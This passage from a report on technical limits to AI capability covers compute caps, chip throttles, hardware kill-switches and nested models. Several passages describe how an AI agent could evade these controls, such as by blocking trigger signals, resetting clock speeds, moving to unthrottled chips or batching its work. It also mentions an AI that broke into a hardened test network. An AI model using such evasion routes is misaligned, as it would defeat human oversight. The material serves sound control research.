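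An earlier version, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), set much lower caps of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running. The cap on running was meant to keep AI near human speed, because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do. Aguirre multiplied 560 trillion operations per token, a figure from leaked information about OpenAI's GPT-4, by the seven tokens a second needed to keep up with human thought. This gives about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, close to some rough estimates of the human brain's rate of computation. A brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years would perform about 10^25 operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4.

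The figure of 560 trillion operations per token looks about a thousand times too high. At two operations per parameter per token, it implies a model with 280 trillion parameters, far more than any model whose size is public. If the true figure is 560 billion operations, a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s allows nearly 18,000 tokens a second, or about 2,500 times human speed. Aguirre's estimate is more accurate for a cluster that serves one conversation, because its chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, but a cluster that serves many conversations at once wastes much less time this way.

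The 2025 rate cap is another 10,000 times looser, so it is no longer tied to human speed. It also wouldn't stop the kind of attack AISI tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run averaged about 1,300 tokens a second. Even if the model uses a trillion parameters for every token, that rate requires only 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is below both versions of the cap. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous general-purpose AI unless the limit is quite low, and relies on legal liability and safety licensing for systems under the caps.

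The training cap would be more disruptive now than when Aguirre proposed it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year up to May 2024. If that continued, the largest training runs would have grown from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to more than 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025.

### A halt below existing models

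Barnett, Scher and Abecassis are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Their 2025 paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grades each measure a halt would need by how ready the technology is. Compute thresholds and data-centre inspections got the top grade, meaning they face no technical obstacle. Controls built into the chips got the lowest, which covers measures without even a working prototype, so for now a cap would depend on inspectors.

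The same researchers and a colleague then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and is below the compute used to train existing open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a cap that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

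A second limit, which supports the first, would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret run on a cluster of legal size would be very slow. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24.

The draft's main weakness is that it restricts training but not the use of finished models. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control inference too, which would be more intrusive. AI hacking may already be close to that point, and a training cap adopted today would not make GPT-6.2 Astra any less capable.

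### Keeping chips apart

Regulators could also make large training runs impractical without counting operations. The thousands of chips in such a run constantly exchange partial results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests letting chips communicate at full speed within an authorised group but only very slowly with anything outside it. Each group could still do useful work, but a developer could not efficiently combine many groups into one large cluster. The limit would not affect games, which don't need thousands of linked chips, but it might slow other large computations. The paper does not settle how slow the outside links should be and describes the approach as speculative.

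*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two ways to enforce such a limit. Data centres could install slow cables and physically separate their groups of chips, which is quick but needs continual inspection. Or manufacturers could build the limit into the chips, which would take years but would be harder to undo. According to the paper, neither is likely to work for long. Google DeepMind researchers had recently shown that developers can spread training over separate clusters linked at about a hundredth of the usual speed and get a comparable model. A developer could also divide a training run into pieces that each stay within the limit.

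Slow links would do little to restrain a trained model. Copies that answer different users need to exchange almost no data, so they can run in separate groups at full speed. The exceptions are models too big to fit in one group and copies that have to coordinate closely.

### A chip that slows down for one kind of work

Export controls limit the performance of the chips that certain buyers can get. This affects everything those buyers use the chips for, harmless or not, and they can partly compensate by linking more chips together. A more selective chip would run permitted work at full speed and forbidden work slowly. Barnett and colleagues list one version, a chip that can run finished models but cannot train new ones efficiently.

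Nvidia sold a product based on this principle in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for games. Its GeForce RTX 3060, released that February, detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran them at about half speed, without slowing games. About three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit on some cards. It put a revised limiter on several models in May 2021, but miners had recovered much of the lost speed by late summer and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

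A limiter for AI chips could be better protected than Nvidia's, since Nvidia's cards were in private homes and nobody inspected them. But its task would be harder, because mining Ethereum was one fixed calculation with a recognisable pattern, whereas training and running a language model consist mostly of the same multiplications. The people trying to defeat it might also work for a government. One consumer product is thin evidence, but it is a good reason not to rely on such a chip for decades.

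*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to all controls inside chips. It argues that a mechanism for checking what a chip is computing amounts to a legally required security hole, and at worst lets the government spy on all AI work. This objection is strongest against chips that report to someone or accept remote commands, and a permanent limit on link speed requires neither.

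### How a cap ages

Even a cap that everyone obeys gets weaker, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

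These costs are in money, but a cap counts operations. When chips get cheaper, more people can afford 10^24 operations, but those operations still produce the same model. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of performance means that compute has become about 1.5 times cheaper each year, since 1.5 is roughly the sixth root of 13. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves a yearly factor of between eight and nine that cheaper hardware does not explain.

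Better algorithms don't account for all of the remainder either. Companies also cut their profit margins when rivals appear, though the LessWrong post *how fast is algorithmic progress in ai inference* notes that this stops once prices reach the competitive level. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of a new capability falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter after two years, perhaps because sellers can charge extra while it is scarce. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, but that algorithms improved only about threefold a year after it used open models to reduce the effect of competition and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

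Those figures are for running models. For training, Scher and colleagues also use a threefold improvement a year. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on restraining AI capability, quotes the estimate behind it: the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Some estimates are much higher, such as the one in the title of the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, though a commenter there argued that the method overstates algorithmic progress.

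If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run capped at *C* operations will, after *n* years, achieve what would take *C* × 3^*n* operations with today's methods. The table shows the results for the draft treaty's limits.

| Years from now | What 10^24 FLOP is worth in today's terms | Cap needed to hold capability steady | Matching limit on unmonitored chips (H100s) |
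|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

A developer could legally train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms. Carlsmith thinks such a ban would be much harder to verify in a rival country than a limit on data centres, because research doesn't need large, visible buildings.

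### Lowering the cap

Regulators can lower the cap as algorithms improve. Aguirre's proposed agency would have this power, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends reviewing all such thresholds at least once a year. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition of countries could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by tightening its limits this way, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

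Lowering a cap does not necessarily make harmless systems worse. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both useful and harmful tasks. If both amounts fall threefold, the usable range for the cap moves down, but the ratio between its ends stays the same. Some useful systems also need far less compute than a cap would allow. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would take nearly eight years to reach that level, even if nobody found a more efficient way to train AlphaFold.

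Harmless work suffers if its methods improve more slowly than the cap falls. Suppose a hospital's model needs a tenth of the permitted compute, and better methods halve that need each year while the cap falls by two-thirds. The model would reach the cap in under six years. General-purpose assistants would also stay at roughly the same level of ability, so their users would miss out on what better ones could have done.

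The limit does the most harm when it reaches home computers. If the limit on unmonitored chips also falls threefold a year, it drops to the power of a single high-end gaming card of 2024 after about three and a half years. Consumer graphics cards can already run capable finished models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one are a year or less behind the leading models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and believe that it would be wrong to try. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* would exempt home computers and accept that some dangerous abilities will eventually run on hardware nobody controls. It recommends using the more powerful, controlled machines to build defences before that happens.

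## Slowing AI inside the chip while it runs

A throttle, unlike a fixed cap, lets a chip run at full speed until somebody has a reason to slow it. Ma and Forzani, with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff at Princeton University, published the most detailed design for one in July 2026. It would go inside a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models.

The Princeton throttle's designers chose hardware because they expect a capable agent to get around software controls. An agent that can run commands and change files on its host machine may also be able to change the settings that restrict it. The throttle has no software interface, so the agent would have no settings to change. The design assumes that nobody can alter the chip itself, not even a human attacker with physical access to it.

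The throttle slows the supply of data to the chip's arithmetic units but doesn't slow the units themselves. How much this slows a language model depends on whether the model is processing input or generating output.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill and memory limits the speed of decode, and that the two phases often run on different servers.

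The reason is how often the chip can reuse what it loads. In decode, it loads the model's parameters from memory and uses them for a single token before it has to load them again. In prefill, one loading serves every token in the prompt. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard formula for the effect:

operations per second = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

*P* is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, *B* is the number of bytes it can read from memory each second, and *I* is the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads.

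Nvidia's H200 chip has a peak rate *P* of 989 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth *B* of 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so memory limits any work with an *I* below about 206 operations per byte. Decoding for a single user takes two operations and two bytes per parameter. This gives an *I* of 1, which limits the chip to 4.8 trillion operations a second, about half a per cent of its peak. Processing a prompt of 4,000 tokens has an *I* of roughly 4,000, high enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

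These labels can change with the workload. A server usually writes answers for many users in one batch, so each time it loads the parameters, it produces a token for every user. *SPAD* (2025) found that large batches make decode depend more on arithmetic and that very short prompts make prefill depend more on memory.

A throttle that slowed only prefill would hardly affect models that reason at length before answering, which are the systems that worry people most. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that these models spend almost all their running time in decode.

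### Four ways to hold up data

Data reaches a GPU's cores through several layers of memory. The A100, the Nvidia chip that Ma and Forzani simulated, has 108 cores. Each core has a small, fast store called shared memory for the tasks running on it. The core sends requests for any other data across the chip to the second-level (L2) cache, a larger store that serves all the cores. If the data isn't there either, the request goes on to main memory, which is far bigger and slower.

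Ma and Forzani tried ten ways of interfering with this traffic and selected four.

The cache-size control reduces how much data the L2 cache can keep. Each piece of data can go into any of 16 slots, and the control closes some of them to new data. At the deepest setting, only two stay open. This slows prefill because many cores reuse the same data from the cache, and with fewer slots they have to fetch it from main memory more often. Decode reuses little data from the cache, so it slows very little.

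The delay control holds each request for a set number of clock cycles before the cache handles it. During prefill, a core waiting for data usually has other work to do in the meantime. During decode, it has very little else to do, so the delay becomes lost time.

The bandwidth control limits the cache to at most one reply every few cycles. This mainly slows prefill, which uses data about as fast as the cache can deliver it.

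The shared-memory control works inside each core, where shared memory is split into 32 banks that can all serve requests in the same cycle. The control groups the banks and lets only one per group serve requests in each cycle, so at the deepest setting only four banks per core are active at a time. It can slow some cores without slowing others, whereas the three cache controls affect the whole chip. The idea came from Malek's undergraduate thesis. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) found that shared memory was a good place to throttle and presented a circuit for doing it.

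The table gives the loss of performance when each control cuts its resource to one-eighth, or makes the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measurable in the same way |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
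| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

Performance here is one divided by running time, so a loss of 80 per cent means the work takes five times as long. None of the four controls slows both phases much, so to slow a whole request, an operator would have to combine the delay control with one of the other three.

Most pairs of controls reduced performance less than would be expected if their effects were independent, because once one bottleneck limits speed, a second makes little difference. Two independent controls that each halved performance, for example, would together leave a quarter of it. A few pairs reduced performance more than expected. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory at the same time has a larger effect.

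The cache-size control is also less gradual than the others. Prefill hardly slows until the data it reuses no longer fits in the cache, and then it slows sharply. The design is meant to let operators respond in proportion to their suspicion, and the bandwidth control suits that purpose better because its effect grows steadily with each step.

### What the simulations covered

These figures all come from Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle. Most of the analysis used two matrix multiplications, one typical of prefill and one typical of decode. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time, so this is a reasonable place to start.

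Ma and Forzani then estimated the effect on three models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They separately simulated the five main operations in each model, at the sizes that model uses, and added up the running times. The prompts had 4,096 tokens, and decode served 128 requests at once. The pattern was similar for all three models, but they did not run a complete model under the throttle.

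The estimate is probably least reliable for long tasks. To produce each new token, a model reads back intermediate results it has stored for every earlier token. Ma and Forzani found that the delay control slows this step, called attention, much less than it slows matrix multiplication. This barely affected their totals because attention took up little of the time in their simulations, which covered at most 4,096 earlier tokens. But *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that at long contexts the stored results can take up more memory than the model's parameters. An agent that has been working for hours might therefore lose much less than 80 per cent of its decode speed.

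The A100 dates from 2020, and the exact figures may not carry over to newer chips. Ma and Forzani expect the same trends because newer chips still depend on caches and shared memory, and they are probably right. Pan, An and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, adjusted the older version of Accel-Sim to resemble an H100, the generation after the A100. Its running times were wrong by 36 per cent on scientific programs and 46 per cent on matrix multiplications, mainly because the older simulator cannot represent some of the ways the H100 moves data. Their updated version cuts the average error on the H100 to 13.5 per cent, so researchers could now repeat the Princeton experiments on a modern design.

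### Cost and speed of the switch

A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit. For the cache-size control, the number needed is

flip-flops = slots × throttle levels × cache banks

The simulated A100 has 16 slots and 40 cache banks, and the design allows eight throttle levels. For each level, every bank stores 16 bits that mark which slots are open. This takes 16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120 flip-flops. Ma and Forzani describe this as the number per level, but the formula already includes all eight levels.

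The four controls together need 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 40 transistors each, they would use about a million of the A100's 54 billion transistors. The count leaves out some supporting logic, and the figure for the delay control may be too low because it assumes each cache bank holds back only one request at a time. If more requests arrive during the delay, they have to queue, so the control also limits bandwidth, which would slow prefill. Holding back 100 requests per bank would take about a million flip-flops, so the throttle would still need only a tiny part of the chip.

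Changing the throttle level takes one cycle, but the work takes longer to settle at its new speed. The cache-size control is the slowest because data in the closed slots stays readable until the model no longer needs it. Ma and Forzani put its settling time at about 80,000 cycles and convert this to 50 milliseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz. The correct conversion is

80,000 ÷ 1,410,000,000 = 0.000057 seconds

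or about 57 microseconds. The published figure is nearly 900 times too long, so the throttle acts much faster than the paper suggests. The shared-memory control settles in about 3.5 microseconds.

Ma and Forzani usually measured settling time from the number of instructions completed per cycle, but this didn't work for the delay control. The cores kept issuing instructions at nearly the normal rate, and the lost time accumulated at the end of the job.

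### Why not just lower the clock speed?

Operators can already throttle a GPU by lowering the clock speed of its cores with a single command, and data centres do this to save electricity. The throttle works quite well on jobs whose speed depends on arithmetic. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) lowered the clock by 17 per cent in tests on A100s and found that training a Llama 3 model took 18 per cent longer. Prefill uses the chip in a similar way to training.

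Throttling a chip usually does little to slow decode, the stage in which a language model writes its answer. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on an H200. When the models wrote answers of about 1,000 tokens, lowering the core clock from 1,980 to 780 megahertz usually slowed them by about 1 per cent or less, because the cores were mostly waiting for memory. Limiting the chip's power to 280 watts, from its usual maximum of 700, also had almost no effect in most cases, but it reduced speed by up to 44 per cent when large batches produced long answers.

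These tests probably understate the effect of a lower clock speed on a busy commercial server, because the software left the chip idle between operations and a slower clock could use up that idle time before it slowed the model. Still, lowering the clock to restrain a reasoning model could cool the chip and leave the model almost unchanged. The delay control would restrain it much more if the simulated 80 per cent loss is roughly right.

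Ma and Forzani also simulated slower clocks for other parts of the chip. Running the network between the cores and the cache at one-eighth speed cut prefill performance by 87 per cent, more than any of the controls they chose. Running main memory at one-eighth speed cut decode performance by 68 per cent. They did not include slower clocks among their chosen controls because these also affect most other programs on the chip, but they still regard the method as crude but useful.

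Changing the clock takes longer than closing the throttle. In *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement*, Velička, Vysocky and Riha (2025) found that a real A100 took about 4 to 23 milliseconds to change its clock frequency. This includes the time for the command to reach the chip, which the Princeton settling times leave out, so the two are not directly comparable. The difference hardly matters, because the AI that broke into AISI's hardened network would have processed only about 30 tokens in 23 milliseconds.

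The more important advantage of the Princeton design is that software cannot reverse it. Clock speeds are set with ordinary commands, so an agent with administrator rights on the host machine could change them back.

### Other work on the same chip

A chip often runs several jobs, and the throttle should not slow the harmless ones. Ma and Forzani applied their controls to six sample programs unrelated to language models, covering scientific computing, graphics and converting data between formats. Most slowed far less than the language-model work. The exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that updates each point in a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. It depends heavily on shared memory, so the shared-memory control slowed it too.

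For comparison, they tried switching off some of the chip's cores. This slowed nearly every program along with the language model, which supports their decision to interfere with memory instead.

Six sample programs at their default settings are a small test, and a hospital's imaging software might resemble FDTD3d. A bigger limitation is that the controls respond to how a program uses memory, whatever its purpose. A language model summarising medical notes uses memory much as one planning an intrusion does, so if both run on the same chip, the cache controls slow both. The shared-memory control could slow one without the other if they ran on different cores, but it has little effect on decode speed.

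### Slower, but no less able

Ma and Forzani count both quality and speed as capability, but their experiments measured only speed. A throttled chip performs the same calculations on the same parameters, so the model can write the same answer if it has enough time.

Quality falls only if the operator or the agent switches to a smaller model to maintain speed. A model with a fifth of the parameters needs about a fifth of the data for each token, so switching to one would roughly offset a fivefold slowdown. Ma and Forzani treat such a switch as the intended result. But an agent with no deadline has no reason to switch. A fivefold slowdown would stretch the 15.4-hour attack on AISI's network to 77 hours at most, which helps only if defenders are watching.

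A short action can do harm at almost any speed. Suppose an agent has already found a password and needs only to write a 100-token command that deletes a database. The AI in AISI's test averaged 1,300 tokens a second. At a fifth of that speed, the agent would still write the command in less than half a second.

Ma and Forzani argue that better software could not recover the lost speed. The programs they tested already adjust to the hardware they run on, so rewriting them should gain little. The argument is sensible, but they did not test whether an AI could do better. Their results also suggest a partial way around the delay control. This control works well on small batches but loses its effect as batches grow, and the prefill controls become stronger somewhere between 512 and 1,024 simultaneous requests. An attacker making a thousand parallel attempts on one chip would be near or past that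 point. The operator could respond by tightening the other controls too, but would first have to know what kind of work the chip was doing.

An agent that can reach other chips can spread its work over several throttled chips or move to an unthrottled one, so it doesn't need to defeat the throttle.

### Who sends the signal

The throttle does nothing until something triggers it. Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate problem and outline two possible triggers. A detector on the chip could monitor the model's behaviour, which would require a much better understanding of what happens inside models than anyone has now. Or a trusted outside authority could send a signal, which the chip would verify before slowing down.

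*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), another undergraduate thesis from the project, describes a way to check such a signal. The authority sends a 64-byte coded message to turn the restriction on or off, and a circuit on the chip verifies it with a stored secret key. A counter stops anyone from recording a message and sending it again. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's clock speed. Forzani tested the circuit in designs for two small GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU.

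He also tried hiding the message in ordinary English sentences. This was less successful, because statistical analysis could tell the sentences from normal text.

Secrecy matters because the chip runs at full speed until a valid message arrives, so an AI that controls the host machine could try to block anything that looks like one. The Princeton design also assumes that an attacker cannot alter the chip, but someone who read the stored key out of it could forge a message that lifts the restriction.

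*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design for a complete shutdown that avoids both problems. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving fresh permission, so blocking the messages turns it off. It checks each permission with a public key, which can't be used to forge one, so the chip holds no secret worth stealing. A throttle could work the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

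Petrie and the Princeton group leave open who should hold this power, though Petrie mentions national regulators or a group of countries. Ansari expects many governments to reject any scheme that lets one authority slow or disable their chips remotely, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share control.

### Throttle or shutdown

Petrie's off-switch consists of thousands of small circuits scattered across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything nearby. Each circuit has an allowance that falls with every operation and rises when the authority grants a new licence. When the allowance reaches zero, that part of the chip stops. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

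The design works better against stolen or smuggled chips than in an emergency on a chip in legitimate use. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a lost connection does not stop honest users. An AI could carry out the whole 15.4-hour attack on one such licence. Shorter licences would allow a chip to be stopped sooner, but more network failures would cause shutdowns. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently.

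A failure or false alarm would do less damage with the Princeton throttle than with a shutdown mechanism, since a chip stuck at its lowest setting still works. If the threat is certain and immediate, as with the agent that has the password, a shutdown is clearly better, provided it takes effect at once.

Neither design exists in a commercial chip. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and remote slowdown as needing research and development, meaning they look feasible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that a related device, a meter that counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. Owners could not add the throttle to GPUs they already have.

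A throttle should also be easier to undo than a power cut, which erases the chip's memory and forces operators to reload the model and rebuild the session. Under a throttle, the model and its stored results stay in memory, so the agent can carry on from the same word. But Ma and Forzani only simulated cuts, and did not measure how quickly performance returned after reopening a control. The switch should take one cycle, but the cache would then need time to refill. Recovery should be measured separately from slowing because, even with ordinary clock control, Velička and colleagues found that raising the A100's clock generally took longer than lowering it. On the newer GH200, one increase took up to 477 milliseconds.

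## Models that can run with part of themselves switched off

A throttled chip still runs the whole model, so the model can produce the same answers, but more slowly. To make the model less capable, an operator can run only part of it. Some language models can now run at several sizes, and switching to a smaller size lowers most of their abilities together. Others store their knowledge of one dangerous subject in a removable part, so an operator can remove that knowledge and keep the rest.

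In both cases the spare capacity is inside the model, in parameters that the present task doesn't need. The rule of thumb of two operations per parameter counts only the active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for a given token:

operations for an answer = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Switching off half of a model's parameters halves the compute it uses per token. This would usually ruin an ordinary model, because its parameters were only trained to work together, so developers have to train a model to run with some of them switched off.

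### A small model inside a large one

Google DeepMind and three universities published an early nested design for language models, *MatFormer* (2023), named after Russian matryoshka dolls. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. MatFormer shrinks the feed-forward blocks because they account for around 60 per cent of the model's size and computation.

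Suppose a feed-forward block has 8,000 neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the input. MatFormer defines four sizes, which use the first 1,000 neurons, the first 2,000, the first 4,000 or all 8,000. Each size contains all the smaller ones, so storing all four takes no more memory than storing the largest. Size *i* computes

output = σ(*x* · *W*₁[first *m*ᵢ neurons]) · *W*₂[first *m*ᵢ neurons]

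where *x* is the signal entering the block, *m*ᵢ is the number of neurons in that size, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ hold the parameters leading into and out of the neurons. The function σ is a simple one that acts on each neuron's value. The neurons after *m*ᵢ don't appear in the formula, so the chip never has to calculate them.

The model has to learn to work at every size. If *L*ᵢ is the error of size *i* in predicting the next token, the training objective is a weighted sum:

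total error = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + *p*₄*L*₄

Calculating all four errors at every step would take a lot of compute, so MatFormer picks one size at random, with probability *p*ᵢ, and trains only that size. Averaged over many steps, this has the same effect as minimising the weighted sum. The first 1,000 neurons belong to every size, so every step trains them, and they become the most important.

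After training, an operator can also use different sizes in different layers. With four sizes and 20 layers there are 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, so the operator can adjust the model's overall size almost continuously. In the best combinations, the layers are similar in size, with the later ones slightly larger.

MatFormer's largest language model has 850 million parameters. Its smallest size uses an eighth of the feed-forward neurons but still has 393 million parameters, because the attention blocks stay the same size. A combination that used 55 per cent of the full model's compute scored only about 1 per cent lower in accuracy. This is very good for efficiency, but it suggests that shrinking the model may do little to make it safer.

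Google uses the design in a product, Gemma 3n. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, the larger model, E4B, contains the smaller one, E2B, which can run without the rest. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* explains that developers can make models of intermediate sizes by choosing between 8,192 and 16,384 feed-forward neurons in each layer and skipping some layers. It describes "elastic execution", in which a model changes size while running, as a future step. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, notes that E2B has five billion parameters despite its name, though it needs about as much graphics memory as a two-billion-parameter model.

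### Halving a reasoning model

In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia took a finished 12-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it to contain nested versions with 9 billion and 6 billion parameters. They first ranked its neurons, attention heads and layers by importance. To rank the layers, they removed each one in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A small added network then learned which parts to keep at each size, while all three sizes learned to imitate the original model.

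By the rule of thumb, the full model performs 24 billion operations per token and the smallest size performs 12 billion. Halving the active parameters therefore saves 120 trillion operations over a 10,000-token answer. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | 12 billion | 9 billion | 6 billion | Loss from halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics up to competition level) | 97.70 | 97.25 | 96.50 | 1.20 |
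| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 83.44 | 80.26 | 77.64 | 5.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 75.83 | 75.42 | 68.13 | 7.70 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.25 | 62.50 | 53.78 | 9.47 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.01 | 66.82 | 60.95 | 7.06 |
| MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge) | 76.20 | 73.45 | 66.65 | 9.55 |
| Average | 77.41 | 75.95 | 70.61 | 6.80 |

The halved model keeps more than nine-tenths of the average score. It loses almost nothing on MATH-500, which the full model had nearly mastered, and loses most on the two tests of knowledge. So a usable range may exist when the useful task is easy and the harmful one is hard. But if the full model completes a harmful task two times in three, the halved model would probably still succeed more than half the time.

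Retrying weakens the limit further, because two attempts by the halved model use the same compute as one by the full model. At the halved model's 61 per cent success rate on LiveCodeBench, two independent attempts would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 68 per cent for a single attempt by the full model, though real attempts would gain less.

The weight given to each size in the training objective affects which size loses performance. With equal weights in the last stage of training, the 12-billion size scored 72.29 on AIME 2025. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from largest to smallest, raised that score to 75.83 and barely changed the 6-billion size's performance. The full size then matched the original model's average score, though it scored about two points lower on each of the two knowledge tests. A developer can therefore add a reduced mode without losing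 much performance at full capacity. The three sizes together take up 24 gigabytes, less than separate 9- and 12-billion models would.

### Using fewer layers or fewer experts

Nesting mostly makes the layers narrower. A model can also save compute by stopping before the last layer, which researchers call early exit. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model makes a provisional prediction after each layer and stops once the probability of its most likely answer passes a threshold, such as 90 per cent. A 40-layer model that stops at layer 30 skips a quarter of the computation. Unusually, the paper uses early exit to improve reliability, by limiting the damage from corrupted material in a prompt.

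A confidence threshold is awkward as a limit on capability because the input determines how much compute the model uses. If a dangerous answer is easy for the model, the model can exit early without making the answer worse. An operator could instead make every token exit at the same layer. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) tested this on an older model, T5-large. Its scores fell almost to zero when every token exited at the first or second layer. With early exit switched on, T5-large also produced abnormally long sentences and took more time overall.

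Training a model for early exit helps, but *LayerSkip* (2024) found that training every possible exit at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. It therefore trained only some of the exits at a time. The title of *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) suggests that early exit also works less well in newer models.

Many recent models already run with most of their parameters idle. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each of the model's 40 layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one that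 every token uses.

An operator could set the router to pick four experts instead of eight. This would halve the computation done by the experts, but not by attention. Setting the router back to eight would undo the change. It is less clear how much ability the model would lose with four, because it was always trained with eight.

The closest evidence comes from Nvidia's next nested model. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a mixture-of-experts model run with 3.6, 2.8 or 2.0 billion active parameters. They shrank several parts at once, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using fewer experts per token. At the smallest size, the graduate science score fell from 72.1 to 57.4 and the programming score from 72.7 to 55.2. These losses are much larger than in the earlier model, for a slightly smaller cut in active parameters. Total parameters also fell from 30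 billion to 12 billion, which may be part of the reason.

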